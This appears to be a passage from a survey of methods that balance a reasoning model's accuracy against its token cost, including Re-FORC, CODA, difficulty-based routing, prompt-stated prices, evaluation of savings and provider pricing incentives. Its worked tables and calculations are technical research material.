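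That ranking makes sense if someone can recognise a wrong answer at no cost and try again. Zellinger and Thomson object that repeated attempts at the same question don't reliably produce a right answer, and that the measure in effect assigns errors the same price in every use. If each error costs $1, the cheaper model in this example costs 51 cents per question and the other costs 14 cents.

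## Methods that decide how long to think

The user's choice of λ sets the penalty for more thinking, but the system still has to estimate the gain. Many commercial services leave that judgment to the user, who picks an effort setting. *Exstill* (2026) collects some developers' figures for these settings. GLM-5.3 solves 31.4% of the tasks on its developer's coding benchmark at high effort, with about 50,000 output tokens per task, and 34.5% at maximum effort, with about 75,000. The two settings therefore score equally when λ is about 0.0012 points per 1,000 tokens.

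Using one effort setting for every task wastes compute on the easy ones. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents at higher effort used far more tokens on tasks they could already solve at lower effort. Several research teams have therefore built systems that set the amount of thinking for each question.

### How the gain from extra tokens shrinks

Zhou and colleagues (April 2026) measured the accuracy of two reasoning models on 60 AIME problems at budgets of up to 16,000 tokens. The last column is calculated from their results for R1-32B.

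| Budget (tokens) | s1-32B accuracy | R1-32B accuracy | Crossover price with the row above, per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24.8% | 28.2% | |
| 2,000 | 33.2% | 37.8% | 0.064 |
| 4,000 | 41.8% | 46.5% | 0.044 |
| 6,000 | 44.5% | 50.2% | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 47.1% | 53.8% | 0.018 |
| 12,000 | 47.6% | 55.8% | 0.005 |
| 16,000 | 45.8% | 54.9% | none |

With free compute, a user should stop R1-32B at 12,000 tokens. At λ = 0.03 the best budget in the table is 4,000, and at λ = 0.06 it is 2,000. (Zhou and colleagues give 6,000 as the best budget at roughly the first of these prices, but their own accuracy figures favour 4,000.)

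The best budget also depends on the problem. On MATH-500, which grades its problems from level 1 to level 5, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. The model began to abandon more right answers than it found after about 2,000 tokens on levels 1 and 2, and after about 8,000 on level 5. In one AIME problem, the model had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000, it had changed the answer to 198 to correct a supposed overcount.

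The evidence is much stronger for the shrinking gains than for the final decline. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, R1-32B's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about half a problem out of 60. On GPQA's science questions, it fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five questions out of 198.

In some uses, extra thinking may not reliably help, however much of it the model does. *The Price of Thought* (2026) tested language models as traders and found that more reasoning effort changed which assets they picked but did not steadily raise returns after costs. A DeepSeek model did no better with maximum reasoning effort than with none.

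### Re-FORC

Re-FORC (Zabounidis et al., ICML 2026) tries to forecast the gain from further reasoning while the model is still working. It adds a small network, called an adapter, to a reasoning model that otherwise stays unchanged. The adapter reads the model's internal activations and forecasts the chance of a right answer if the model stops now, after another 512 tokens, after another 1,024, and so on up to 8,192.

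To train the adapter, Zabounidis and colleagues recorded full solutions to mathematics problems and cut each one off at regular intervals. At each cut they had the model answer from its unfinished reasoning, usually eight times. They derived the adapter's training targets from the share of correct answers at each cut.

The system then computes an index for each possible amount of further thinking:

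index = 1 − λ*t*/*p*.

Here *t* is the number of further tokens, not the answer threshold, and λ is the price per token. *p* is the forecast chance of a right answer after those tokens. The system keeps thinking if the highest index exceeds *R*, the estimated chance that the best answer so far is right.

Suppose a system's first answer to a problem has a 60% chance of being right, so *R* = 0.6, and the system is deciding whether to make a second attempt. The table shows invented forecasts for that attempt at two prices per 1,000 tokens.

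| Further tokens, *t* | Forecast, *p* | Index at λ = 0.02 | Index at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | −1.00 | −9.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 8,000 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

At the lower price, the highest index is 0.90, for 4,000 tokens. This exceeds 0.6, so the system makes the second attempt. At the higher price, the highest index is only 0.50, so the system keeps the first answer.

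The index is the value of *R* at which the expected gain from a second attempt equals its charge. The second attempt is right with probability *p*, which raises the value of the best answer from *R* to 1, so the expected gain is *p*(1 − *R*). With 4,000 tokens at the lower price, the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 points and the charge is 0.08.

Because the system looks at every budget, it can get past the flat start that would stop a one-step rule.

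The formula assumes that the system can keep the better of its two answers. If it can't tell which is better and submits the second, the gain is only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. If the first answer is 80% likely to be right, a system following the index still makes a second attempt, although swapping one 80% answer for another gains nothing and the attempt loses 0.08 points. Re-FORC's savings therefore depend on how well its estimates separate right answers from wrong ones.

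Zabounidis and colleagues tested it on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and four mathematics benchmarks: MATH-500, AMC 2024, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They compared it with three alternatives:

- fixed token limits, enforced by budget forcing
- DeepConf, which stops a line of reasoning when the model's confidence over the latest 512 tokens falls below a cutoff
- reasoning that ran up to the overall maximum of 8,192 tokens.

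Re-FORC's headline compute saving of up to 26% at equal accuracy is the average over the four benchmarks for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with fixed limits. Compared with DeepConf, the saving for the same model was 21%. At equal compute, Re-FORC's largest advantage over fixed limits was about 4 percentage points of accuracy for each model, at budgets between 1,500 and 4,000 tokens.

The forecasts had other uses. When the system could choose among all three models, its peak accuracy was 1.7 percentage points above that of the largest model alone, and it matched that model's accuracy with 10–12% less compute. When it could make repeated attempts, its accuracy at the largest budgets was 7.5 to 13.9 points above that of the best version of DeepConf. A variant that switched between several unfinished attempts could do even better above 50,000 tokens, but below 25,000 it did worse than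 finishing each attempt in turn.

A user can change the penalty λ at any time without retraining the model. The paper's values of λ are hard to interpret, though, because the unit is unclear. It calls λ = 0.0004 high and measures compute in chunks of 512 tokens. If the penalty applies per chunk, using the full 8,192 tokens deducts only 0.0064 points, but if it applies per token, it deducts more than 3. Penalties from different papers can't be compared unless the papers give the unit.

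The adapter's training and all of the tests used mathematics, so the tests don't show whether the forecasts would hold up on other subjects. Zabounidis and colleagues report that the adapter is sometimes overconfident, which leads the system to keep sampling when it should stop.

### Building the price into training

An older approach trains the model itself to reason less when reasoning doesn't help. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their reward on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For each line of reasoning it is

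log(probability of the right answer with the reasoning) − log(probability without it) − γ × number of tokens,

where γ plays the part of a token price. The model wrote four lines of reasoning per question, and training repeated the ones with above-average rewards.

This reward differs from net utility because it uses logarithms. Raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% gives the same reward as raising it from 40% to 80%, although the first adds 0.01 to expected accuracy and the second adds 0.4.

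De Sabbata and colleagues trained two Llama models on science, commonsense, mathematics and logic questions. The reduction in generated tokens ranged from 23%, for the smaller model compared with STaR, to 42%, for the larger model compared with worked examples in the prompt. STaR trains a model on its own successful reasoning without regard to its length. Accuracy also rose slightly. For example, the larger model scored 63.5% with an average of 146 tokens, while the STaR version scored 61.9% with 215.

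CODA, which Wu and colleagues published in March 2026, varies the token price with difficulty. During training, the model attempts each question 16 times, and the share of right answers measures how easy the question is for that model. A right answer earns

1 + (0.2 × hardness − 0.2 × easiness) × relative length,

and a wrong answer earns nothing. Relative length runs from 0 to 1 and compares the answer with the other attempts. Easiness rises from 0 to 1 as the success rate goes from 75% to 100%, and hardness rises from 0 to 1 as it falls from 25% to zero.

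If all 16 attempts are right, a right answer with a relative length of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.84, and one with a relative length of 0.2 gets 0.96. If only two are right, the longer answer gets 1.08 and the shorter one 1.02. So on hard questions, using more tokens to reach a right answer raises the reward instead of lowering it.

On an 8-billion-parameter model, CODA used an average of 2,982 tokens, 16% fewer than the 3,546 used by GRPO, which is the same reinforcement learning without the length term. CODA also had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested, at 65.6%. Most of the reduction came from easy questions, where CODA used over 60% fewer tokens. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it reduced the average from 722 tokens to 168 on GSM8K's school mathematics, but only from 9,618 to 8,863 on AIME 2024. A plain length penalty used fewer tokens overall on that model, but its accuracy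 on AIME 2024 was 22.1%, compared with 25.4% for CODA.

These methods fix the compute penalty during training, so a user who wants a higher penalty than the developer chose would have to retrain the model. With Re-FORC, the user only changes a number. The methods can also differ on hard questions. CODA encourages longer reasoning on them, but Re-FORC at its highest penalty gave the hardest problems a smaller share of the tokens.

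### Answering first, then deciding whether to think

A model's quick answer can help predict whether the question needs more thought. *When to Think Deeply* (He and Feng, 2026) describes a system that first gets an answer of about five tokens from a fast model. A trained controller then uses the question, the answer and the model's confidence to estimate how much a slower reasoning model would improve the result. It subtracts the expected cost, multiplied by a weight λ, and calls the slower model if the difference exceeds a cutoff.

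They tested it in June 2026 on 5,000 mathematics problems. The table compares the controller with two simpler ways of choosing the same number of questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| How the system chose questions for the slow model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast answers only | 47.90% | 5 | | |
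| At random | 46.76% | 518 | 55 | 112 |
| Lowest confidence | 48.22% | 583 | 87 | 71 |
| Controller | 48.92% | 519 | 111 | 60 |

The controller called the slow model on 410 questions (8.2%) and raised accuracy by about one percentage point. It chose which questions to send better than the alternatives did, but the average number of tokens rose a hundredfold. The accuracy gain outweighs the extra tokens only if the price is below 0.02 points per 1,000 tokens. Judging by their published figures, He and Feng used a price of about 0.03, and net utility fell from 0.4789 to 0.4731. They had set the cutoff to maximise accuracy within a limit on slow calls, so the fall doesn't mean that the controller malfunctioned.

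The controller removes about one error per hundred questions, so an error penalty *L* above about 0.6 would give it the higher score at the same compute price.

The results of the random choices imply that the slow model was also less accurate than the fast one, solving only about a third of the problems compared with almost half. The experiment is a fair test of the controller's ability to choose, but it provides little evidence of how much a strong reasoning model would add.

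*ThinkJev* (2026) applies the same idea to decisions with a fixed set of options. Its method gives the model's direct answer if the model's confidence passes a cutoff, and otherwise lets the model think. As in Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, the user chooses a target error rate for the direct answers, and the method uses labelled examples to set the cutoff. The target doesn't measure whether the extra thinking on the remaining questions is worth the compute.

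### Stating the price in the prompt

A simpler method would be to tell a model the penalty for computation and let it decide how much to use. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 PopQA questions. The model could answer from memory or first search for a relevant text. Searching multiplied the reward for a right answer by a stated factor between 0.1 and 0.65, so a lower factor meant a larger penalty.

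If the model has a 20% chance of being right from memory and a 60% chance after searching, it should search whenever the factor is above one-third. A wrong answer earns nothing with or without a search, so the factor lowers the score only when the model searches and answers correctly, whereas a penalty like λ would apply to every search.

| | Searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
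| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Price stated, no thinking | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Price stated, with thinking | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Price and calibrated confidence stated, with thinking | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Without thinking, the model searched almost every time, regardless of the penalty for searching. With thinking, it searched less often but adjusted only weakly to the penalty. It tended to answer if it had produced a plausible candidate and to search otherwise. Ding and colleagues then used other questions to recalibrate the model's stated confidence and put the result in the prompt. The model now searched much more often when the penalty was small. The average reward rose by only 0.01, which could be due to chance.

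Another experiment used a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize and checking a box reduces the reward. Qwen3-8B played the best strategy in 23% of games, and in 94% when the prompt stated the probability that each box held the prize. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because no player could reliably find the best strategy without those probabilities. But the 94% result shows that a small model can weigh a reduction in reward against a probability when it is given both numbers. Moon similarly found that, with error penalties, some models could apply a threshold to a supplied probability but not to their own confidence.

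Training on a reward that penalizes compute did not by itself teach the model to adjust its choices to the penalty. In a coding task, the model could test a file's format before running its program or run the program straight away. After reinforcement learning it always tested first, even when running the program carried a relatively small penalty. When the model also received probabilities for the possible formats during training, it varied its choice with the penalty, and the average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

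Larger models have trouble with changing prices too. *CostBench* (2025) tests whether agents can find the cheapest sequence of tools for a task and revise their plan when conditions change. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), drawing on earlier research, says that even leading models do not reliably follow the cheapest plan when tasks become more complex or tool costs change. It proposes making the decision outside the model, using a trained rule that compares the payoff from stopping at the current set of tools with the best payoff from any larger set, much as Re-FORC compares all the budgets ahead.

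These tests put a price on searches, tool calls and program runs. A price per reasoning token may be harder for a model to act on, because the model would have to track how much it has written and predict the value of further reasoning.

### Adding the option to abstain

None of the objectives above includes a reward for declining to answer. Davidov and colleagues' rule does allow abstaining partway through the reasoning, but it doesn't penalize token use. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a system that draws several answers from a model, shows them all to the model, and has it choose between answering, asking the user a question and abstaining. The more the answers disagreed, the more often it asked or abstained. The paper reports token use, but the system can't save compute by abstaining early because it draws all the answers before making this choice.

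Re-FORC's forecasts could support both decisions if the system used how widely the possible outcomes vary, as well as their average. Its adapter already predicts a distribution for each budget, but the system uses only the average. Suppose *L* = 3 and the average forecast after more thinking is a 75% chance of being right. If the chance will be 75% whatever happens, answering would earn 0 points on average, no better than abstaining. But if it will be either 50% or 100%, with equal probability, the system can abstain in the first case and answer in the second, for an average of 0.5 points before the cost of the tokens.

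### Measuring whether a method saves anything

He and Feng's results show that a single price is not enough to judge a cost-aware system. An evaluator should plot accuracy against cost over a range of λ, and include fixed token limits as a baseline. A method with its price built in, such as CODA, appears on this plot as a single point. If errors carry a penalty, the evaluator should plot the score instead of accuracy, and make a separate plot for each value of *L*.

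Unfinished replies have to be treated the same way for every method, because their treatment can change which method scores as more accurate. *Settle* (2026), which trains a model to stop once its answer is stable, used 40.4% fewer tokens than a simpler adjustment. Its accuracy was 0.84 percentage points higher when the models had to finish on their own, although chance could explain that difference, and 0.2 points lower when the software forced an answer.

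**Compute used by the forecaster.** Re-FORC's forecaster is an adapter that adds little work while the model is running, but its training data took many sampled answers. To use invented numbers, a forecaster that takes 100 million tokens to prepare and saves 500 tokens per question breaks even after 200,000 questions. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) avoids a separate forecaster by training the model to make the forecasts itself, through output values that it computes at every step but doesn't otherwise use.

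**Tokens and money.** When a model answers a single question, most of the cost comes from reasoning. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts reasoning's median share of spending at 94.7% across various benchmark runs. Coding agents divide their spending differently because they reread long files and earlier messages at every step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that, at low effort, output made up 3.6% of an agent's tokens but 53.6% of its cost, while reused input made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the cost.

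Cutting reasoning can increase the total cost. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, switching reasoning off made agents take more steps, and the cost of input rose from $0.0021 to $0.0258. This increase was larger than the saving on reasoning tokens.

The number of calls isn't a safe substitute for the number of tokens. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) points out that reasoning length varies from call to call, so a method that skips a quarter of the calls may save more or less than a quarter of the tokens. The cost of a call can also depend on how a program makes the request. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) tested a model whose documented default was high effort. Requests that explicitly asked for high effort cost about one cent more per call than requests that left the setting blank.

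If a system generates ten answers at the same time, the user pays for all ten but waits only for the longest. *Zero-Overhead Introspection* therefore penalizes compute and delay separately. Compute and delay can also move in opposite directions. In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had models decide, before answering a medical question, whether it needed reasoning. On 500 questions about research papers, this cut Qwen2.5-7B's tokens by 47% and its running time by 45%. On the same questions, Llama-3.1-8B used 7% more tokens but took 13% less time.

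### When the provider decides how long to think

In the methods described so far, the system that controls how long the model thinks is meant to save compute, which the user also wants. But a provider that charges by the token may earn more when the model thinks for longer.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers. Each can run its model with little thinking or a lot, and charges 25% more than its costs. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. The table shows the first provider's options, and its last three columns are calculated from these figures.

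| | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | Value to user after paying | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little thinking | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| A lot of thinking | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |

The second provider's best offer is worth only about $0.38 to the user, so the first provider can choose more thinking without losing the user. Doing so quadruples its profit but halves the value to the user, and their combined benefit falls from $1.15 to $0.80. Competition limits this behaviour only if a rival's offer is good enough that the user would switch.

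In simulations with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-based models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that such a market could be up to 19% inefficient. They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality, and the user's payment depends on how much more value the winner offers than the runner-up. Providers would then profit from extra compute only if it improved the answer enough. The auction needs a trustworthy measure of quality, which is easier to obtain for mathematics problems than for open-ended requests.

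A dishonest provider could go further and bill for samples that the user did not need. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, simulated this for majority voting on AIME problems. They found a median of 3–5 unnecessary samples per problem, but an average of 70–101 because a few problems had very many. They present no evidence that any provider does this. Users can protect themselves by requesting samples one at a time and deciding when to stop, or by agreeing on a fixed price per answer.
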